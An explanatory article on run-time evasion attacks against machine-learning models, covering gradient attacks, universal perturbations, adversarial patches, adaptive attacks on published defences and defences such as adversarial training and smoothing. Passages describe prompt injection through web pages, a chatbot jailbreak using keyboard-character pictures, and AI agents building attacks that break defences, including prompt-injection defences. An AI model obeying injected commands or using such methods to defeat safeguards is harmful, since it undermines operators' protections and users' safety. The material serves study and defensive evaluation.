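# Evasion attacks, adversarial patches and universal perturbations against deployed models, and the sectors in which they matter

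## What a run-time attack on a deployed model is

An evasion attack deliberately changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker does not alter the model or its training data. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and researchers have produced them for photographs, speech, video, text, computer files and network traffic.

How much such an attack matters depends heavily on who can reach the model's input. Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign in a public street, and every passing car with a camera then feeds that sticker to its recognition model. A retailer's sales forecasting model may use similar mathematics, and a researcher with full access could probably make either model err. But the forecasting model typically runs on the firm's own sales records, stock records and calendar, and outsiders have no way to enter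 data into it.

### Training, deployment and the parts of a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes numbers as input (the brightness of each pixel, say, or the presence of each word) and returns an output such as a category or a quantity. During training, developers run the model on many examples whose correct answers they know. A loss function scores each output, with higher scores for worse answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower the scores. During deployment, the weights usually stay fixed while the model handles new inputs that come without correct answers.

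These parts are simplest in spam filters. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied two filters that give each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words present, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not, and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On that scale, adding a word with weight −0.01 provides one hundredth of the reduction needed to get the median message through, and adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

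Models that choose among many categories compute a score for each and return the category with the highest score. This confidence score often looks like a probability, but a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The gradient with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, that give how fast the score or the loss would change if that number rose slightly. In the spam filter, the gradient is the list of weights. In a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple units, the slopes differ from one input to the next, but they can still be computed with calculus. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input to increase the loss.

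An image classifier gives one answer for a whole picture. Cars and roadside cameras need an object detector, which proposes many rectangles within the picture, each with a label and a confidence score, and keeps those that score high enough. To hide an object from a detector, an attacker must spoil all the rectangles that cover it, at several scales. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes detectors as harder to attack than classifiers for this reason.

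Evasion happens entirely at deployment. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by slipping altered examples into the data. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which makes the model react to a trigger, such as a small square of pixels, that the attacker shows it later. In a privacy attack, the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model, usually by sending the model inputs and studying the outputs. Backdoors are the easiest of these to confuse with evasion, because a trigger stuck to a stop sign may look just like an adversarial patch. But the patch exploits a weakness left by ordinary training rather than one planted by an attacker, so inspecting the training data for tampering doesn't protect against it.

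### Three forms of altered input

In the oldest form of attack on image models, the attacker computes a small change to the pixels of one photograph, often to all of them, that makes the model put it in the wrong category. Each new photograph needs its own computation. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any one input value, or to the input as a whole under a stated measure. When the budget is small, people usually see nothing wrong with the altered photograph.

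A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a model err on most inputs an attacker adds it to. It too spreads over the whole input and is normally faint. The attacker computes it once, from a sample of typical inputs, and can then apply it to images created later. Vassilev and colleagues credit the construction to Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers, and note that a pattern computed on one network design tends to work on others.

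An adversarial patch is a pattern, often printed, that is confined to one region and makes a model err wherever it appears. The attacker can change the colours within that region as much as they like and doesn't need to keep the patch faint. Anyone can see it, though a passer-by may take it for graffiti or a design on a shirt. Like a universal perturbation, it doesn't have to be recomputed for each new scene.

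The same two constraints on the altered input x′ can describe both a patch and a faint perturbation. Biggio and Roli (2017) set them out in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field. The first, d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, limits the distance between x′ and the original x. The second, x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub, sets a lowest and a highest permitted value for every pixel. A tight distance limit with all pixels free to change produces a faint, spread-out perturbation. If the attacker instead sets both pixel limits equal to the original value everywhere outside some region, only that region can change, which produces a patch. Some distance measures favour a slight blur across the image, while others favour a few strongly altered pixels that look like salt and pepper.

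The definition therefore doesn't require the change to be invisible. Biggio and Roli call the idea that adversarial examples should be as small as possible the main misconception about them. It came from research into the instability of neural networks, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) points out that an input that only just crosses the boundary fails as soon as the operator shifts the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to make the model confidently wrong. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting a model's accuracy against a growing budget. A single success rate means little unless the budget, ε, is reported with it.

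### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer the attacker chose in advance, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Untargeted attacks are generally easier because the attacker can aim for whichever wrong category is nearest. The distinction disappears when there are only two categories, as in a spam filter. The meaning of "targeted" varies between papers. Vassilev and colleagues use it, as here, for the choice of answer. Biggio and Roli keep an older usage, in which it means that the attacker singles out particular victims or samples, and they call the choice of a wrong answer "error-specific".

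Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its weights and design. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and might, for example, know the type of model but not its weights. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal, and Vassilev and colleagues justify studying them mainly as a way to test models against the worst case.

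An attacker can partly make up for missing knowledge of the target model. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who collects data similar to the target's training data, has the target label it where possible, and trains a surrogate model on the result. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on the surrogate and then uses it on the target. In a query attack, the attacker instead refines the attack by sending many inputs to the target itself. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically use fewer than 1,000 queries.

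Biggio and Roli also doubt that a pure black box exists. Someone attacking a malware detector must know at least roughly what it examines. If it analyzes how a program behaves when it runs, adding code that never executes will have no effect. An attacker targeting an image model knows more from the start, because the input is the pixels.

Access is a separate matter from knowledge, and it takes three main forms:

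- **A file.** The attacker writes the object that the model will examine, such as an email, a program or a PDF, but the object has to keep working. Biggio and colleagues treat removing content from a malicious PDF as infeasible, which leaves the attacker with additions.
- **An API**, meaning a connection through which software sends inputs to a model and receives answers. Here the attacker controls the exact numbers and can try again.
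- **The scene before a camera.** The attacker controls an object and never the pixels. Distance, angle, lighting and the camera's own flaws all alter the pattern before the model receives it.

An attacker who knows how a model works can do little with that knowledge without access to its inputs. A thief who copied every weight of the retailer's forecasting model would still need a way to write into the sales records. The passer-by at the stop sign has access but lacks knowledge of the model, and can make up for this by using a pattern that someone else has computed.

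### From spam filters to neural networks

Deliberate evasion of learned models predates the current interest in neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but practical work began with spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Every change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that takes the message below the filter's threshold and makes them only if the cost is less than the gain from getting through. For example, a spammer will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The classifier can then anticipate the changes and adjust. This economic view of attackers is still useful, although the model assumed that each side knew all of the other's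 parameters.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek soon dropped that assumption and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. In their work on good words, they tested attacks on two filters trained on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. Padding a message with random dictionary words made it look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the best word lists, adding fewer than 150 words got half of the blocked spam past either filter, without any feedback from it. An attacker who could send test messages needed about 30 words.

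The more accurate of the two filters was more vulnerable in one respect, which its accuracy on ordinary mail did not reveal. It let through 31 per cent less spam than the other at the same rate of false alarms, but its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for the other. Adding a single well-chosen word could therefore achieve almost two-thirds of the score reduction a spammer needed.

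Models with curved decision boundaries can also be evaded, although researchers hoped for a time that they would hold up better than such weighted sums. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, found that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of malicious samples, and attributed this to the model's nonlinearity. But that strategy suited linear models. In work first published the same year, Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, followed the gradient instead and easily evaded nonlinear detectors.

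Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently found the same weakness while trying to understand what image networks learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, and the changes they found were hardly visible. They coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed a series of altered photographs, all of which a well-known network labelled as an ostrich.

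Two of their comparisons explain why the finding caused alarm. About half of a set of handwritten digits were still classified correctly under random noise heavy enough to make them barely readable, but none were after computed changes roughly one-sixteenth as strong. Computed changes made for one small network also caused a second, of a different size, to misclassify 20.3 per cent of the images, while stronger random noise caused it no errors. Robustness to bad weather or a dirty lens is therefore poor evidence of robustness to an attacker.

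### NIST's line between evasion and prompt injection

The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2 E2025) sorts attacks first by whether the system is predictive AI, which assigns categories or estimates quantities, or generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems. The main deployment-time attacks they list for generative systems are direct prompting attacks, which come from the system's own user, and indirect prompt injection, which arrives through a web page or document that the system reads. The index lists evasion only under predictive AI and prompt injection only under generative AI. The document is voluntary guidance, but it gives engineers and security staff a shared vocabulary.

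The division has a technical basis. A large language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so a sentence hidden in a web page can act as a command and override the developer's instructions. A traffic-sign classifier has no instructions to override, so an attacker can only raise or lower its scores and, at most, make it output a wrong label. Where a language model controls other software, an injected command can also lead the system to carry out an action the attacker chose.

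The line is less clear in practice than in the index. Generative models can do predictive jobs, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and Vassilev and colleagues list one attack on chatbots under evasion. In that attack, users spelled out a forbidden term as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answered a request it would have refused in plain English. A firm that replaces its phishing filter with a language model is exposed to both kinds of attack, because a sender can reword the message until the score drops or include a line instructing the model to mark it as safe.

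## Computed changes to single images

How attackers compute a change is easiest to see with an image classifier, because its input is a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), ordinary image files store each value in steps of 1/255. With a budget of ε = 2/255, the attacker can change every value by at most two steps, which people usually cannot see.

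### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a model scores a category with a weighted sum, as the spam filters did, and each of its 150,528 weights is either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one input value by 2/255 moves the score by less than 0.00001. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower every value with a positive weight and raise every value with a negative one. All the contributions then push the score down together, and it falls by

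150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the score moves by only about

√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003

The aligned change has about 388 times (the square root of the number of inputs) the effect of random noise of the same size. If the correct category leads by 1, the aligned change eliminates the lead, while the random noise barely changes it.

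Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that computed changes did far more damage than stronger random noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that this happens because most networks behave almost like weighted sums over short distances, rather than because the functions they compute are complicated and curved. Small changes therefore add up when they all push a score in the same direction. In a weighted sum, the advantage of such aligned changes over random ones of the same size grows with the number of inputs, and is only about 55-fold for a 32 by 32 pixel color picture. Real networks do curve, so this ratio illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how far any particular network's scores will move.

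### From one step to many

With a neural network, the attacker starts from the loss L(x, y) for an image x with correct label y. Close to x, the loss changes almost in proportion to the changes in the input:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each δᵢ is the change to one input value, and each gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that value. The attacker wants the largest possible sum with every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. Since the terms don't affect one another, the attacker can choose each one separately, taking +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper:

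x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the full list of slopes, and "sign" keeps only whether each is positive or negative. The attacker then clips any value below 0 or above 1 back to that range. The computation takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the slopes. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

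The formula uses only the signs of the slopes because the budget limits the change to each value separately (an ℓ∞ limit). If the budget instead limits the straight-line length of the whole change (an ℓ2 limit), the best single step changes each value in proportion to its slope. Robustness measured under one limit is weak evidence of robustness under the other.

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. In a curved network, slopes measured at the original photograph may point the wrong way by the time the attacker has moved every pixel by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and measuring the slopes again after each:

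1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the slopes there and take a step of size α, smaller than ε, in the direction of their signs.
3. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the limit, and trim values outside 0 to 1. This is the projection.
4. Repeat, often for tens of steps, and perhaps start again from other random points.

For example, a pixel with an original value of 0.500, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and steps of 2/255 may end up anywhere from 0.469 to 0.531. If it starts at its original value, four steps upward take it to the upper limit, and a fifth has no effect. But if its slope changes sign because other pixels have moved, later steps bring it back down, a correction FGSM can't make. Vassilev and colleagues credit an early iterated version of FGSM to Kurakin and co-workers. PGD became a standard test after Madry, Makelov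 and colleagues used it to attack and train networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the worst error within it. Carlini and Wagner's attack, also from 2017, fixes the error and looks for the smallest change that causes it. In its ℓ2 form, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

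The first part is the squared length of the change. The second, f, is the highest score of any other category minus the score of the category the attacker wants. Reducing f raises the wanted category's score relative to the others until it leads by a margin κ that the attacker has chosen. After that, f stops falling, and only shrinking the change can reduce the total. The constant c sets how much f counts relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the label never flips, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attacker tries several values. Setting κ above zero produces a confident error instead of one that barely crosses the boundary, a distinction Biggio and colleagues had insisted on.

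The attack works on the network's raw scores, before the last step turns them into something like probabilities. This allowed it to defeat defensive distillation, a well-known defence that trains a second network on the first one's softened outputs. The second network's probabilities come so close to 0 or 1 that the slopes of an ordinary loss nearly vanish, but the raw scores still have useful slopes.

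A single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness, so researchers now usually run several. The common package is AutoAttack, which combines four: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one classifier's accuracy on 1,000 photographs was 48.4 per cent under PGD and 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack, with the same budget of 4/255.

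### Attacks without the weights

All of these methods except Square Attack need the model's gradients, which an outsider rarely has. An attacker without them can run PGD on a surrogate model and transfer the result to the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe surrogates trained on the target's outputs, as well as attacks that use several models at once and never query the target. Transfer works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. Demontis and co-workers found that success depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

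Transfer attacks take little effort but are unreliable. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) tested one on a filter meant to catch web-page images altered to mislead an AI detector of deceptive page designs. The attack used three well-known image networks as surrogates. Of the altered images, 19.6 per cent got past the filter, and 8.4 per cent got past it and also misled the detector. An attacker might accept those odds with many images to try, but probably not with a single attempt.

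In a query attack, the attacker cannot compute the target's gradients and instead uses its answers to learn how changes to the image affect the output. If the answers include scores, the simplest method is to raise one input value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two scores. That takes two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for one complete gradient of a 224-by-224 color image, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Practical methods use fewer queries by changing many values at once in random directions and averaging the results. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the score gets worse for the correct label, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient.

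If the target returns only a label, the attacker cannot tell whether a small change has helped. The Boundary Attack therefore starts with an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original photograph in small random steps, rejecting any step that makes the model answer correctly. The final image is close to the original but just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. Later methods, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, need fewer queries because they use the labels on either side of the boundary to estimate its direction.

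Recent methods, which Vassilev and colleagues say need fewer than 1,000 queries, are therefore a large improvement on the naive approach, but the number varies. It rises when the perturbation budget is tight or the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. AutoAttack allows its Square Attack 5,000 queries per image. Queries cost almost nothing in a laboratory, but a commercial service may charge for each one, limit their rate or close the account, and it can easily detect hundreds of nearly identical images from one customer. Operators can also withhold scores. Some deployed models never return an answer to the attacker, who then has to work on a surrogate or obtain a copy of the product.

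### Adversarial training

The most successful defence trains the model on the attacks themselves. Goodfellow and co-workers had already mixed FGSM images into training. Madry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to a training image. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it, and the trained network's robustness depends on how well the attack does this. A network trained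 on single FGSM steps can learn a loss surface on which one step fails to find a harmful change but several steps still succeed.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well such training works. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. On that list, an ordinary network classifies 94.78 per cent of unaltered test images correctly and none under attack. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The ImageNet row, compiled from the same leaderboard in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), covers photographs in 1,000 categories and reflects AutoAttack alone.

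| Data and budget | Model | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best entry (2023) | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Highest under AutoAttack (2024) | 78.80 | 62.12 |

Going from nothing to nearly 74 per cent accuracy under attack is real progress, but an attacker who changes each pixel value by about 3 per cent of its range still defeats the best listed model on more than a quarter of a very easy set of pictures. Progress on the leaderboard has also slowed. When Bunzel compared all 186 entries in July 2026, the newest model dated from 2024.

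Bunzel mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, which papers on these models seldom make plain. On average, robust models scored 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same design on ImageNet and 7.6 points below on CIFAR-10, although about half of the design matches across the whole comparison are approximate. The gap depends heavily on which models are compared. The best robust CIFAR-10 model makes about 6.3 errors per hundred unaltered images, against 0.5 for the best ordinary model Bunzel found. A firm using the robust model would face those extra errors every day, even if it were rarely attacked. Bunzel's table shows a gap of only about one point for this model, but the ordinary network listed there is smaller and had no extra training images, while the robust model had 300 million synthetic ones.

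Adversarial training also takes far more computation. With ten PGD steps per batch, the developer performs about eleven forward and backward passes where ordinary training needs one. Once trained, the model runs as fast as any other of its size. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves robust accuracy less than it improves ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the work behind the top CIFAR-10 entry, drew on 238 training runs. It projects that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness on these small images. A better method could overturn that extrapolation, but the projection makes waiting for larger computers a poor plan.

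### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because a stronger attack may always turn up. Randomized smoothing does provide one, within limits. Instead of classifying an image once, the operator makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change of ℓ2 length less than

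R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the smoothed model's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and R is called the certified radius. The idea is that a small shift of the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it. If one label wins by a wide margin across the cloud, it must still win after the shift, whatever direction the attacker chooses.

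Suppose σ is 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, and 99 per cent of noisy copies get the same label. If the runner-up label gets the other 1 per cent, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The linear example moved all 150,528 values by 2/255, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 3.04, which is far outside this radius. A larger σ extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and co-workers certified 49 per cent of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

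Smoothing requires extra computation when the model is in use, because the operator can only estimate p_A by classifying many noisy copies of each image. The certificate must also allow for sampling error. If all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, a certificate with 99.9 per cent confidence can reach a radius of about 2.5σ. If all of 100,000 agree, the radius rises only to 3.8σ. At 100,000 copies per image, certifying every frame from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would require three million classifications a second. Smoothing is therefore better suited to services that can spend longer on each image than to moving vehicles.

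Other methods prove robustness by calculating how far any permitted change could shift the values inside the network. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24 per cent at 8/255, close to its accuracy of 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack. The trade-off is that it classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

### How adaptive attacks broke published defences

Most proposed defences have been simpler than either of these. Some use a second model to detect altered images, and others try to clean the image before the classifier receives it. Their record is poor. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Breaking one defence is so routine that researchers rarely consider it publishable, and attack papers tend to target several at once. One paper targeted ten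 in 2017, and later papers targeted eight in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022.

The usual mistake is to test a defence with an attack designed for an undefended model. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classification. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. The model appears robust although the harmful changes still exist, a failure known as gradient masking. An adaptive attacker applies the rounding normally in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing slopes in the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the slopes over several draws of the noise.

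*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression and added noise, two defences that need little computation, on images of web-shop pages that an AI agent reads. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defences, accuracy was about 40 per cent with either. An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, cut accuracy to 8.3 per cent with compression and 12.1 per cent with noise. The sample was only 60 pages, but the falls are too large to put down to chance.

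A defence can fail even after its inventors have tested it with adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) recounts that the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had all come with adaptive evaluations. Inventors may stop at the first attack that fails, while outsiders have good reason to keep looking. RobustBench therefore accepts stronger attacks on its entries and lists the lowest accuracy any attack has produced beside the AutoAttack figure.

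The correction to MeanSparse's score shows why the second column is useful. The technique, which suppresses small variations inside a trained network, appeared to raise the best CIFAR-10 model from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An adaptive attack using BPDA then reduced the modified model to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original. Another defence, built on top of an existing robust model, scored 71.28 per cent. Attack images computed on the underlying model and transferred to the new one helped reduce that to 64.20 per cent. Adversarial training still protected both models. Several entries without it, including some from leading conferences, score below 2 per cent.

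### Attacks built by AI agents

Adaptive attacks used to need a specialist who could read a defence's code, find the step that hid the gradients and work around it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent can do this alone. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of image defences from researchers' own code and added 24 that had been rewritten as clean teaching exercises. The agent receives a defence's source code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can alter each one. It succeeds if the altered images reduce the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

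The agent works in four stages: run the defended model, obtain usable gradients, try a single FGSM step, and extend it to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, got 31 of the 51 research implementations to run, extracted gradients from 22, made FGSM work on 13 and finished with 11 successful attacks. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before the first attack step. Twenty of these were at the first stage, often because complicated image-processing code was hard to convert, and nine were at the second. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library. The agent also had trouble with the attacks themselves, and never found the remedy when a defence masked its gradients.

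Results improved within months. In the final conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of the research implementations and 79 per cent of the exercises, while a combination of agents broke 37 and 87 per cent respectively. Agents could thus break a substantial minority of real defences unaided by mid-2025. The earlier version gives a cost of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. A model might have seen published breaks of some of the defences in training, but this probably helped little, since giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

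Those scores almost certainly understate what agents can do at the end of 2026, because so many of the early failures were ordinary programming problems. However, the agents started with the defence's code and had unlimited attempts. Automation reduces the expertise an attacker needs, but it doesn't give an outsider access to a model whose code and answers are private.

Later evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three defences against prompt injection and built adaptive attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 per cent. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 published attack methods wrote new algorithms, mostly by recombining and tuning known parts, and these outperformed all the published methods. *Claudini* recommends attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence.

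## One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation works on many images, so an attacker does not have to compute a new one for each image, as with PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports finding one for each of the six image classifiers tested.

### Two conditions and an algorithm

Write k(x) for the label a model gives to image x, and v for the universal perturbation. It has to meet two conditions:

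- ‖v‖ ≤ ε
- k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share ρ of images

The first keeps the pattern within the perturbation budget. The second sets a target for the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds v. This rate compares the new prediction with the model's earlier one, not with the correct label, so a fooling rate of 80 per cent differs slightly from an error rate of 80 per cent, since the model already had some of those images wrong.

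The attacker needs the model's weights and a sample of typical images, and then works through the sample:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the first image.
2. If adding v already changes this image's label, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push Δv that takes x + v across a decision boundary.
4. Add Δv to v, and project the result back to the budget.
5. At the end of the sample, measure the fooling rate. If it is below the target, go through the sample again.

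For step 3, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundaries near an image as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats until the label changes. The projection in step 4 depends on the limit. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2,000, the attacker scales down every value in a pattern of length 2,500 by a fifth. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker clips each value separately. Either operation can undo an earlier success, so one pass is rarely enough. The procedure isn't guaranteed to reach its target, and it doesn't look for the smallest pattern that would.

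Later researchers often use a simpler method. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) ran ordinary PGD but averaged the loss over a batch of images, so that each step improves the perturbation for the batch as a whole.

### Fooling rates on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per category, and tested it on 50,000 others. They limited the perturbation's size in one of two ways. The first limit allowed each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by at most 10. The second allowed the perturbation an ℓ2 norm of at most 2,000, about 4 per cent of the norm of an average image. Under the ℓ2 limit, fooling rates on the test images ranged from 82.0 per cent for GoogLeNet to 90.3 per cent for VGG-16.

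The table gives the rates, in per cent, under the other budget. Each row is the network used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the network under attack.

| Computed on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| VGG-16 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
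| GoogLeNet | 39.8 | 39.2 | 45.5 | 78.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

The average fooling rate was 84 per cent on the network used to compute the perturbation and 52 per cent on the others. Perturbations transferred best between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. VGG-19 would have been a good surrogate for an attacker who didn't know the target, because its perturbation fooled every other network more than half the time. However, all six networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and an outsider's surrogate may have less in common with its target.

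A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of the test images.

### Why one pattern works on so many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offered a geometric explanation. For many images, they computed the smallest change that flips the label, which points straight at the nearest decision boundary. Most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. If the boundaries around different images faced in unrelated directions, no single pattern could fool the model much better than random noise.

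They tested the idea on CaffeNet, using patterns with an ℓ2 length of 2,000. A random pattern fooled the network on 10 per cent of images. A random mixture of the 100 most important shared directions fooled it on nearly 38 per cent of images not used to find those directions. This is good evidence that the directions matter, although the full algorithm reached 85 per cent by choosing the best combination.

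The other explanation is that the perturbation acts as a strong feature of some category, much as stripes suggest a zebra. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already noticed that their perturbations pushed most images into a few "dominant" labels that the researchers had not chosen. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared all the category scores a network gave to a photograph, a perturbation, and the two added together. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the photograph acted as little more than background noise, since the scores for the sum followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph.

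If that is right, an attacker shouldn't need the original training images, since any varied set of images should work as background. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations from unrelated images, and these worked about as well as perturbations computed from the training data. But the dominance was weaker for untargeted perturbations, the kind used in the 2016 experiments, so the explanation fits those less well.

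Park and colleagues found both support for the feature view and a limit to it. Their targeted universal perturbations contained recognisable fragments of the target category, such as birds or dogs' heads, and the most recognisable fragments were the most effective when used alone. These perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas the effect of perturbations made for single images fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

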